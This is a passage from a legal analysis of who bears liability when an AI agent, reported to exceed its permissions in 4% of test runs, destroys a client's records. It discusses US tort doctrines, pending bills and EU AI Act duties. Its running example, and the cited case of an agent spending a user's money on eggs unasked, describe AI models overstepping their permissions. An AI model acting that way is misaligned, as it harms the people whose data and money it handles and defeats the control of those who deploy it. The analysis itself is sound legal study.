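The client would do better to blame the decision to run without approval. The 4% figure then helps show why that decision was unreasonable, and the client has to prove only that approval would have prevented the damage. That this management would have ignored the report doesn't matter, because the legal test is what a reasonable firm would have done with the information. If a reviewer would have caught the bad change four times in five, the client has shown that approval would probably have saved its records. The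 client would ordinarily fail to prove causation if the reviewer would have caught it only two times in five.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, one of the captains testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received the forecast. An integrator's employees can provide similar evidence. If the company began requiring approval the day after an engineer read the report, that would suggest it would have done so earlier had someone read the report then. Under Rule 407, the client generally could not use the change to prove negligence, but a court may admit it for another purpose, such as showing that requiring approval was feasible if the integrator disputes that.

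Sometimes the report did not contain the relevant figure, so reading it would have changed nothing. In that case, a client cannot win by proving that the integrator ignored the report.

To hold the fine-tuner liable, the client must also show that the integrator would have seen the warning and acted on it if the fine-tuner had kept it. Evidence that the integrator never opened model cards would help the client show that the integrator was careless, but it would also help the fine-tuner argue that removing the warning made no difference.

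Finally, the harm must be of a foreseeable kind. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that courts should relax this requirement when autonomous AI agents injure people, because developers could otherwise say that the exact chain of events was too novel to predict. A published failure rate reduces the need for this change. Once the developer has reported that the model exceeds its permissions, an integrator that should have read the report can hardly call an unauthorised edit unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted which client it would affect.

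### The American Law Institute's AI project

The American Law Institute is trying to work out how tort law applies to AI in *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project its Council approved in October 2024. Two law professors, Mark Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan, are drafting it. Their advisers include judges, academics and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

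Courts have decided too few AI cases for another Restatement. In *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a May 2026 podcast interview from Consumer Finance Monitor, Geistfeld said that there was "very little law" to restate. He cited no ruling that treats a system card as notice to a downstream firm. Such a ruling may exist, but for now lawyers will mostly have to argue from cases about wheels, asbestos and recalls.

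Geistfeld's approach assigns duties according to what each firm can control. The developer chooses the original training data, so it is mainly responsible for that data. A fine-tuner can be similarly responsible for the data it adds. When a developer only builds the model and other firms deploy it, those firms are the ones that can monitor its use. This approach fits the worked case well, because only the integrator could have put a person between the model and the client's records.

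He also thinks that California's and New York's disclosure laws can work alongside tort law. If everyone can see which safety measures the large developers use, courts can build better practices into the standard of care. His point was about developers, but a client could extend it to integrators. Published advice to have a person approve each change is evidence that the precaution was known and practical.

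Another of his suggestions would make notice less important. He thinks a court might plausibly judge an AI agent's behaviour as it would a person's when the agent does work that people used to do, such as online transactions. A human clerk who altered clients' files without permission would ordinarily be careless. If a court held the integrator responsible for its agent on the same basis, the client would not need to prove what the integrator had read.

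The project may not help the client soon. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the project covers bodily injury and property damage, so whether lost data counts as property damage matters here as well. The first drafts deal with firms that supply AI, and Geistfeld said that a second round would address the liability of those that merely use it. An integrator that sells a records service is a supplier, but a company that runs a model only on its own premises may not be covered until the second round.

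The American Law Institute scheduled an advisers' meeting on the draft for 26 June 2026. The Council and then the full membership must approve a finished section, and Geistfeld expects the whole project to take about a decade. But courts sometimes cite the institute's preliminary drafts, so the draft could influence a case like the client's much earlier.

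## Does publication discharge the developer's duty to warn?

Publishing a warning on a website will rarely be enough to discharge the developer's duty to warn. The developer must take reasonable care to get the warning to people who can act on it. It can sometimes rely on another firm to pass the warning on, but it usually has to prove that it had good reason to trust that firm. That is far easier to prove for a known customer than for someone who downloads a model anonymously.

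If the client in the worked case sues the developer, it must first show that the developer owed it a duty of care. That again depends partly on whether lost records count as property. If they do, the next issue is whether the published report was an adequate warning.

### What makes a warning adequate

In California, as in most states, a supplier must warn about dangers that it knew of or could have discovered from available scientific knowledge. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, courts should consider a warning's content, clarity and force, and who is likely to use the product. The warning must also reach the product's likely users.

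The facts of *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (Supreme Court of California, 2016) illustrate several ways a warning can fall short. In the 1970s, Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to the manufacturer Johns-Manville. Johns-Manville required the bags to carry the label "Breathing asbestos dust may cause serious bodily harm." The label did not mention cancer, or that crocidolite was worse than other asbestos. A plant supervisor recalled that the crocidolite bags had no labels until the early 1980s. No label on the bags would have reached William Webb, a warehouseman who handled the finished cement pipe from 1969 to 1979. The pipe carried no warning. Webb learned in 2011 that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer.

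The developer's warning has better content because it includes the danger, a rate and a precaution. But "exceeded its permissions" could mean opening the wrong file or wiping a database, and an integrator would want to know which. An engineer is also much more likely to notice the warning in the instructions for connecting the model to a records system than on page 140 of a system card. Adding a warning for every trivial fault would make the important ones easier to miss, since people learn to ignore uninformative ones.

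The person at the integrator who decides whether the model can edit records without approval needs the warning most. The integrator's client cannot add a reviewer to the service, but a warning might lead it to keep its own backups.

Under the Restatement, a supplier that could reasonably have made a product safer ordinarily cannot simply warn of the danger instead, however good the warning. If the developer also supplies the tool that lets the model edit records, the client could argue that the tool should have required a person's approval by default.

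### Relying on a buyer to pass on the warning

The jury in *Webb* assigned 18% of the fault to Special Electric, 49% to Johns-Manville and the rest to others. The trial judge threw out the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that it did not need to warn a buyer as expert as Johns-Manville. The Supreme Court of California held that the judge was wrong to do so.

It also adopted the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, a defence for suppliers that rely on a buyer to warn others. The supplier must prove that it adequately warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn people further down the supply chain.

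Special Electric had not proved either point conclusively. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but no evidence showed that it knew of crocidolite's particular danger, and one of Special Electric's salesmen had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

*Webb* concerned a raw material, but Morrison Foerster's *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) suggested that the ruling could apply to many types of component supplier. A developer could use it most easily when it sells through a reseller. If it emails the 4% figure to the reseller, it has probably warned its buyer. A web page might do as well if the contract directs the reseller to it. The developer then has to show that it could reasonably expect the reseller to tell the integrator,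 and the court gave three factors for judging this:

- how serious and how likely the harm is
- how likely the intermediary is to pass on the warning
- whether the supplier could effectively warn the end users itself.

The second factor may count against the developer. The court noted that a firm has a reason to withhold a warning that would make its product less attractive, and a reseller advertising full automation may not want to mention human approval. A supplier also can't ignore known facts suggesting that its warning won't be passed on. Researchers have found that application developers usually drop the notices that come with models, so a developer that does nothing to prevent this is taking a known risk. Its position would be stronger if its contract required resellers to pass on the report and it sometimes checked that they did.

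A developer that warns the integrator directly has a good argument that it need not warn each client. In *Persons v. Salomon* (1990), a maker of ski bindings had told a rental shop that the bindings could fail with certain untreated boots and had explained how to treat the boots. A California appeals court held that this warning was enough. The maker had no effective way to warn each skier, and the shop had its own duty to its customers. An integrator likewise has its own duty of care to its clients.

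The majority in *Webb* called the "should have been aware" argument a narrow exception, for buyers so expert that a warning would only tell them what they already know. A public report does not make a reseller an expert if the reseller has never opened it, so publishing the report would not by itself let the developer use this exception to skip the email.

Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye would have removed the exception. In her partial dissent, she wrote that a supplier could easily put a warning in its offer, contract or packaging. Otherwise, each firm in the supply chain could assume that the next one already knew. She also thought that information technology might now let suppliers of raw materials find out who is at risk and warn them. This argument applies even more strongly to a developer that has its customers' email addresses.

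The defence is hardest to use for open-weight models. The court would let a jury infer actual reliance from the dealings between supplier and buyer, but a developer has no dealings with an anonymous downloader.

### Defences that remove the need for a warning

Under the sophisticated user doctrine, a supplier need not warn trained people about a danger generally known in their trade. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician heated pipes containing refrigerant and was hurt by the gas it gave off. He lost, whether or not he knew of the danger himself, because technicians had generally known of it for decades.

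Safety data sheets described that danger, and state rules required employers to train workers from them. The AI laws do not require integrators to train engineers from transparency reports, so one developer's web page is unlikely to make a fault common knowledge. The developer could point to well-known stories instead. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that spent $31 of its user's money on a dozen eggs without being told to. Such stories may show that integrators know agents can overstep, but not that they know this model does so in 4% of runs. Special Electric lost on a similar distinction.

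The bulk supplier doctrine protects firms that sell basic materials for others to process. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), a silicone supplier had no duty to warn patients who received breast implants made with its silicone, even though the supplier knew what the implant maker was doing. The California court set four conditions for this protection: the material is not inherently dangerous, the buyer is sophisticated and buys in bulk, manufacturing substantially changes the material, and the supplier has only a limited role in the finished product. If a fine-tuner substantially changed a model, the developer might compare the model to silicone. But a model that already overstepped its permissions when it left the developer looks more like asbestos, which is inherently dangerous.

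Under the component parts doctrine, a supplier is not liable merely because someone builds its component into a defective product. The supplier can be liable if the component itself was defective, or if it took part in the integration and the integration made the finished product defective. A component can be defective because it lacks an adequate warning about its own dangers, so a developer cannot use this doctrine to avoid the issue of the 4% figure.

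| Defence | What the developer must prove | Could a web page be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated user | Firms in the integrator's trade generally knew, or should have known, of the specific danger | Not by itself |
| Sophisticated intermediary | It warned its buyer, or knew the buyer was or should have been aware; and it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others | Perhaps for warning the buyer, but it does not prove reliance |
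| Bulk supplier | All four *Artiglio* conditions | It makes little difference, because the defence does not depend on a warning |
| Component parts | The model was not itself defective, and the developer did not help integrate it in a way that caused the defect | Only by helping to show that the model came with an adequate warning |

### Google's role in the Character.AI case

The component parts doctrine has already come up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied a component of the app. In May 2025, the judge let that claim continue because the complaint alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, but did not decide whether the allegation was true.

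According to Ramakrishnan, Bloomberg Law reported in January 2026 that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases. The settlement left the judge's reasoning untested at trial or on appeal.

A developer that only sells standard access to its model has a good argument that it takes no part in what customers build. One that sends engineers to help an integrator design its records service is much more exposed to liability. It would also struggle to show that publishing the 4% figure on a web page was adequate warning, since its engineers could have told the integrator at a meeting.

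### Faults found after release

Suppose the developer discovers three months after release that the model oversteps its permissions in 12% of jobs lasting more than an hour. Even if SB 53 does not make it update its transparency report, tort law may require a warning. Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a business that sells or distributes products should warn after the sale if four conditions hold:

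- it knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property
- it can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk
- it can communicate the warning effectively, and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

States differ on whether to recognise such a duty. Where they do, a developer with hosted customers will often meet all four conditions. It knows who holds each account and can email them or post a notice where they manage the model. Ramakrishnan points out that it can also monitor the model, change it or suspend access. A developer that could email every customer but only updated a web page would look careless. A developer that sells through a reseller can at least ask the reseller to forward the warning.

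With open weights, the developer can't correct the copies that other people run, and the condition that the people who need warning can be identified will often not be met. The developer could still update the model card and the download page at almost no cost, and a court might consider that sufficient. A web page therefore comes closest to discharging the duty to firms that run open-weight copies, although they are the firms least likely to see it.

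This could give developers a reason not to learn who their users are. Asking for an email address before each download would make later warnings possible but would burden researchers who value anonymous access. Because developers may not be able to warn users later, they should put the warning in the files people download and require anyone who passes on the model to include it.

### Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence

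Ramakrishnan, a drafter of the American Law Institute's AI project, says ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Many other scholars prefer strict liability, which would make developers pay for some harms even if they were careful. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would discourage useful features, because a developer would bear all the costs of a general-purpose model but receive only part of its benefits.

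He imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnoses a patient. The university may be liable, but he thinks the developer should not be unless it had some reason to suspect that the university would be careless. Courts have similarly refused to hold makers of sound components strictly liable for defective finished products, partly because the makers could not insure against every possible use.

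Under this approach, each downstream firm answers mainly for its own carelessness. Products liability could be harsher on these firms, because it can make every commercial seller of a defective product liable. Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible, for example, that a hobbyist who builds a freely released model into an app should pay for a flaw in the model. He also argues that products liability would miss some harms that negligence covers, such as those from a stolen model or one the developer uses only internally.

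Publication would not automatically protect a developer under this approach. A developer that knew its reseller was withholding the report from customers would have a specific reason to expect trouble.

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law that could help the client. First, developers would have a duty to guard against some purely financial losses, including those from behaviour that would be a tort or crime if a person did it. A clerk who deliberately wiped files without permission might well have committed both, so the client might not need to prove that its records were property. Second, a jury could infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone. On one version, a malfunction would be behaviour that the developer specifically did not want. The report would then help the client, because the developer described the behaviour as exceeding the model's permissions.

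He worries about cases like this because liability can discourage developers from testing their models and publishing what they find. A plaintiff can use the results to show that the developer knew of the danger, and even to seek punitive damages. If the developer had never run the test, there would be no 4% figure for a plaintiff to use. He thinks strict liability would make this worse, and wants regulators or independent experts to oversee testing.

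Courts could reduce the problem by giving developers some credit for a clear, well-placed warning. But if publication were a complete defence, a developer could release a needlessly dangerous model as long as it described the danger honestly.

### Who can sue over a false or incomplete report?

Suppose careless testing led the developer to publish a rate of 0.4% when the true rate was 4%. The integrator read the report and decided human approval was unnecessary, and the model then destroyed the client's records. The kind of loss mainly determines who can sue the developer for negligent misrepresentation.

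The rule for physical harm is fairly broad. Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm, including property damage, that results when another person reasonably relies on it. The liability extends to third parties whom the speaker should have expected to be in danger. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), several school districts had written letters recommending a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. A student alleged that he later molested her, and the Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue over the letters even though she had never read them. If a court treated its records as property, the client could similarly argue that the integrator's reliance was enough.

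The rule for financial loss is narrower. Section 552 generally limits liability to the person or limited group that the speaker intended to guide or knew would receive the information. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors lost money on Osborne Computer after its auditor approved its accounts. The Supreme Court of California held that the auditor owed no general duty of care to outsiders who relied on its report, and that only people it had intended to influence could sue for negligent misrepresentation. The court was concerned that an auditor could otherwise face liability far out of proportion to its fault, and thought sophisticated investors could protect themselves.

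A public report has no obvious limited group of readers. If its loss is purely financial, the integrator will have trouble under *Bily* unless it can show something more specific, for example that the developer prepared the report for a reseller's shortlist of five integrators, all choosing a model to edit client records.

Under an exception in Section 552, someone with a public duty to provide information can be liable to the class of people that the duty protects. An integrator could argue that SB 53 creates such a duty. But the act probably doesn't cover ordinary failure rates, and it probably wasn't meant to protect businesses choosing software. Liability for a lie extends further, to people the developer intended to deceive or had reason to expect would rely on the lie.

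An incomplete report is harder to challenge than a false one because silence alone is not usually a misrepresentation, although a half-truth can be. For example, if the developer wrote that it had tested whether the model obeyed permissions and had found no catastrophic risk, a reader might wrongly conclude that the model rarely exceeded its permissions. A visible redaction is less likely to mislead readers.

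These claims all require someone to have relied on the report. An integrator that never opened the report cannot claim to have been misled by it, but may still be able to sue for failure to warn. Ramakrishnan notes that some courts presume such plaintiffs would have heeded an adequate warning. The developer could try to rebut that presumption with evidence that the integrator ignored every other model card it received.

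### Three proposals for changing the rules

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, comes closest to letting developers avoid liability by publishing. It would give them immunity from certain civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a specification of how the model should behave, and give professionals clear documentation of its known limits and failures. It would have to update these within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new failure. The immunity would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. The records integrator is not a learned professional, so the bill would help the developer only if the case involved someone like a lawyer using the service for a client.

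Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Ramakrishnan describes it as creating a federal right to sue AI developers based on products liability principles. Plaintiffs could sue for failure to warn, among other grounds, and a developer could cite publication in its defence but would not be immune because of it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability.

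The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures released in July 2026, would make the developer of a frontier model its legal manufacturer. The developer could avoid this by proving that someone else substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would changes that the developer should have known its release would make possible. A developer of open weights would therefore find it hard to blame an ordinary fine-tuner.

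A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether the developer had documented the model's limits and remaining risks "in a form usable by downstream distributors and deployers." It would also consider whether the model supported suitable human control, such as approval of each action, that people could realistically use. The developer in the worked case would get some credit for publishing the 4% figure, but the client could still argue that the approval system was impractical.

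| | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would do | Give developers immunity for some professional uses | Create a federal products liability claim | Treat frontier models as products under state law |
| Effect of publishing safety information | A condition of immunity | Relevant to failure to warn | Relevant to whether the model was defective |
| Status | Introduced in the Senate in June 2025 | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 | A proposal with no legal force unless a state enacts it |

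The two federal bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### Should downstream firms bear the loss?

Developers already use contracts to shift losses to their customers. In its October 2023 survey of five developers' terms, the Future of Life Institute found liability capped at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. Some terms also contained indemnities, which require the customer to cover certain claims against the developer. Anthropic's was the broadest, covering essentially any claim related to a business's access to its models, even if the business had followed the terms.

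Those terms are now old, and developers revise them often, but Anthropic's August 2025 terms for Bedrock still capped most liability at a year's fees. Since late 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also promised to defend many business customers against copyright claims. Developers will evidently accept some risk to win customers, but a promise about copyright would not cover lost records.

In the worked case, a liability cap does not bind the client, but an indemnity can still change who pays for the client's loss. Suppose a jury assigned 30% of the $2 million loss to the developer, 10% to the reseller and 60% to the integrator.

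| | Share without an indemnity | Share if the reseller indemnifies the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $600,000 | $0 |
| Reseller | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Integrator | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |

The reseller would pay 40% of the loss despite being only 10% at fault, if the clause was broad enough to cover the developer's own negligence. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void such an indemnity for liability under the act. It would also void terms that "waive, limit, or predetermine the forum or governing law" for claims. It is unclear whether "limit" covers caps on damages or only restrictions on where and under what law people can sue.

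Much of the loss could reasonably fall on the integrator, which chose to let the model edit valuable records and could have added a reviewer or kept backups. If developers had to cover every customer's losses, they would probably raise prices for everyone, so a café that uses the model to draft menus would help pay for the risks of unsupervised record-keeping. Developers might also stop selling the model for useful but risky work.

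The case is much weaker for the reseller, which cannot repair the model or put a reviewer in the integrator's office. A large cloud company may be able to negotiate a lower price for taking on the risk, but a small reseller usually has to accept the developer's terms. The developer has the test results and can change the model, but an indemnity gives it less reason to do so.

Courts dividing a loss under the model bill would consider how much information each firm had about the model's behaviour. Clear, usable documentation could therefore reduce the developer's share and increase the integrator's. If the developer had kept the 4% figure to itself, it would have a much weaker argument that anyone else should pay.

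## How does European Union law pass safety information downstream?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a developer to give documentation about its model to firms that build the model into their own products, even if they have no contract with the developer. The Act covers models supplied in the EU wherever the developer is based. The integrator in the worked case could therefore ask the developer for information instead of relying on what it finds online. The new Product Liability Directive requires software makers to pay for some kinds of harm even if they warned about the danger. Neither law treats a firm as knowing what a developer has published.

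### What the developer owes the integrator

The AI Act calls the developer the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can perform many different tasks and go into many products. It calls the integrator the "provider" of an AI system, the finished product that contains the model.

Article 53(1)(b), as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires the developer to keep documentation up to date and make it available to system providers "who intend to integrate" the model. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, let them comply with their own duties under the act, and contain the items in Annex XII. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*, the first of these items are the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it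 can go into, its acceptable use policies, its release date and how the developer distributes it.

Annex XII does not list failure rates. Evaluation results belong in a separate technical file, which the developer gives to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, only on request. But the annex is a minimum, so the integrator can argue that nobody has a good understanding of a model's limitations without knowing that it exceeded its permissions in 4% of test runs. The developer might reply that its test results are trade secrets, which the article protects. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that suppliers may regard performance information as commercially sensitive. In the worked case, the trade-secret argument would fail because the developer has already published the figure.

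According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has enforced them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has the capabilities that create this risk. This threshold is a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model, so the developer of an open-weight frontier model will normally owe integrators documentation too.

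### Which documents are public and which a firm must request

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that follow its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign the code and must show compliance by other means.

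The code's transparency chapter includes a form that marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers such as the integrator.

| Information | Who can get it | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the training content | Anyone | The developer publishes it |
| Contact details for requesting documentation | Anyone | A developer that signed the code publishes them |
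| Intended uses, use policy, integration requirements and the names of any parent models | Integrators and authorities | The developer offers it to integrators without waiting for a request; authorities ask through the AI Office |
| Anything else an integrator needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations | Integrators | They ask, and a signatory normally answers within 14 days |
| Training methods, evaluation results and energy use | The AI Office and, through it, national authorities | The AI Office asks |

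One field on the form could carry the developer's warning. In it, the developer lists either the types of system that suit the model or the types that the model should not be built into. A developer could write that the model should not be built into systems that edit records without a person's approval. But the developer could also comply by listing suitable systems, such as "conversational assistants", without mentioning records.

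The developer must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. If the developer and the integrator later disagree about what the documentation said on a particular day, the relevant version should still exist. Under American law, it is less certain that an old version of a page on a developer's website will still exist.

A disadvantage of this route is that firms receiving the documentation must protect any trade secrets in it. An integrator might therefore learn of a fault but be unable to show its client the developer's figures, though it could still tell the client to keep backups.

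The code encourages developers to publish their documentation but does not require it. Under its separate safety chapter, signatories need to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's transparency report is therefore more reliably public, but it may contain less that an integrator can use.

Incident reports also go to the AI Office rather than to integrators. They cover more incidents than California's. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must report serious harm to property within 15 days, so a loss too small to count as catastrophic in California might still have to be reported. Signatories must also tell downstream deployers and users how to report incidents.

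### Buying through a reseller

The integrator can rely on Article 53 even if it bought access from a reseller, because the article's only condition is that the firm intends to build the model into an AI system. The developer also cannot pass its duty to the marketplace. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the model's provider.

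The developer may not know that the integrator exists, so offering the documentation "proactively" probably means posting it, or clear instructions for getting it, where any integrator can find it. If the developer ignores a request, Article 89 of the act lets the integrator complain to the AI Office. A complaint could lead to a fine, but it would not compensate the integrator for damage in the meantime.

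A reseller that sells only access to the model has a weaker claim to the documentation, because it is not building an AI system. The client has no claim under Article 53, because it bought a finished records service, and must ask the integrator instead.

### Supply-chain agreements for high-risk systems

The act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. An ordinary records service is unlikely to qualify as high-risk. But if the client starts using the service to rank job applicants, the client becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it has changed the system's purpose.

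The integrator would have to help the client comply. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the text as amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 package of changes to the act. The original provider must now tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" where relevant to compliance. An integrator that knew of the 4% figure would have to disclose it. The integrator can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its service into a high-risk system.

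Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model or other component for it. The agreement must specify what information and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are supplying a general-purpose AI model.

It is unclear how Article 25(4) applies when a reseller stands between the integrator and the developer. Schnurr suggests that the integrator could make separate agreements with each, or contract only with the reseller, which would then get what it needs from the developer. He concedes that the wording favours separate agreements but recommends following the existing contracts, since an integrator may not be able to identify every supplier further up the chain. He would also impose the article's duties only on suppliers that contract directly with the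 integrator about the high-risk system.

Schnurr's approach is more practical, but the integrator would depend on a contract it cannot see, because, as he acknowledges, Article 25(4) specifies little about what the developer owes the reseller. The wording on open-source suppliers also counts against his direct-contract condition. Anyone can download an open-weight model without contacting its developer, yet legislators deliberately kept developers of such models within the article's scope. The think tank that published the paper received support or input for the project from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer, though Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.

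### Instructions for use and the EU database

Article 26 comes closest to requiring a downstream firm to read safety information. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer of a high-risk system must take suitable steps to follow the instructions that come with it. The deployer must also assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

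If the instructions for a high-risk system require a person to approve every change to a record, a deployer could hardly excuse itself by saying that it never opened them. But these instructions come with the product, and the article does not require deployers to search for reports on the websites of companies they have never dealt with.

The EU database is a register of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 26(8), a public authority that finds that a system is unregistered must not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. Public authorities therefore have a reason to look systems up, but private companies have no equivalent duty. The rule applies when an entry is missing, and under it an authority is not presumed to know everything in an existing entry. The database lists systems, not the models inside them, so the integrator could not use it to look up the developer's model.

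The Omnibus delayed these rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, deployers must comply from 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product safety laws. The same dates should apply to Article 25 because it is in the same section of the act.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A fine-tuner takes on a model provider's duties only if it changes the model a great deal. The act sets no threshold for this, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that a fine-tuner becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

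Suppose the developer trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which puts the one-third threshold at about 6.7 × 10^25. A fine-tuner that uses 10^23 operations to teach the model to handle medical invoices is far below the threshold, at 0.05% of the original amount.

If a fine-tuner does not know how much compute the developer used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk. A fine-tuner that uses 5 × 10^24 operations on the same model is well below the threshold if it knows the original figure but above the substitute threshold if it does not, so it has a good reason to ask the developer.

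A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, including any new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too, and the fine-tuner must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The Commission currently expects few modifications to reach the threshold. Its guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could interpret the act differently.

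In the variant of the worked case, a fine-tuner that used 10^23 operations would owe the integrator no documentation under Article 53. The integrator could still argue that the model remains the developer's and, if it can trace the model to the developer, ask the developer for documentation.

Compute is also a poor measure of danger. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the improvement techniques studied raised test performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. In the same research, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They also cite work showing that fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. A fine-tuner could therefore make a model much more dangerous while using far less than a third of the original compute.

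### Three ways to regulate firms that modify models

Williams and colleagues compare three ways for the EU and the United Kingdom to deal with this gap.

Governments could regulate firms that modify models directly. A regulator could then act against a firm that removed a safeguard, without waiting for the original developer to act. But this would greatly increase the number of regulated firms, many of them small. Some might leave the market because compliance is expensive, while others might ignore the rules because they don't expect to get caught. Firms that modify a model through a developer's servers may also lack the access they need to find and fix new risks.

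Governments could instead require the original developer to guard against risky modifications, for example by checking customers' identities, monitoring their activity or restricting what they can change. Many developers already do some of this, though many of these measures would be impractical for open-weight models. A developer might respond to such a requirement by banning modifications, which would increase its market power, or by keeping customers' conversations for long periods. It could also set up a separate company to do fine-tuning that the rules prohibit.

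The third option is to clarify how tort law applies or issue voluntary guidance, without adding new regulation. This is cheap and flexible, but many small firms may ignore guidance, and injured people often can't see enough of a developer's work to prove that it was careless.

Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and duties on the original developers. They would regulate modifying firms only if enough harm followed. Even then, they would cover only firms that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or had other reason to believe the risk had become unacceptable. An explicit warning from the original developer about that kind of modification would be one sign of such a risk.

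Under that proposal, a published warning could help decide whether a fine-tuner had to register with the regulator and show that its model was safe enough. The outcome is less clear for a fine-tuner that never read the warning. "Reason to believe" sounds like the American "reason to know", so a regulator would need to write the rule more broadly to cover firms that never looked for warnings.

### Liability for defective software

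The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It covers AI and other software, according to Inside Privacy. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text.

Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. When Reed Smith counted, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Some of the twelve expected to finish in the autumn, so more states have probably finished since. Directives generally don't bind private companies until they are written into national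 law, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older law in the meantime.

The directive would not help the client in the worked case. Article 5 gives only natural persons a right to compensation, and Article 6 covers lost or corrupted data only if the data is not used for professional purposes. A company that loses business records worth $2 million must sue under contract or national tort law.

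Suppose instead that the integrator also sells its service to households, and the model destroys one customer's family archive. The customer would need to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Several firms could be liable under Article 8:

- the integrator, as manufacturer of the service
- the developer, if its model was a defective component that made the service defective
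- the fine-tuner, if it substantially modified the model after release and then supplied it.

Under the directive, whether a modification is substantial depends mainly on whether it changes the product's risks, not on how much computing power it took. A fine-tuner that used 0.05% of the original compute could therefore have none of a provider's duties under the AI Act and still be liable as a manufacturer. It would have a defence if the defect was in a part of the product that its changes did not affect.

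A reseller is usually liable only if the customer asks it to name an EU-based manufacturer or importer, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. Denmark wants to keep a stricter rule, under which the distributor would have to show that it did not make the product dangerous once the customer has proved the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Texas's innocent-seller statute puts the burden of proof on the injured person instead.

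### How far a warning protects the developer

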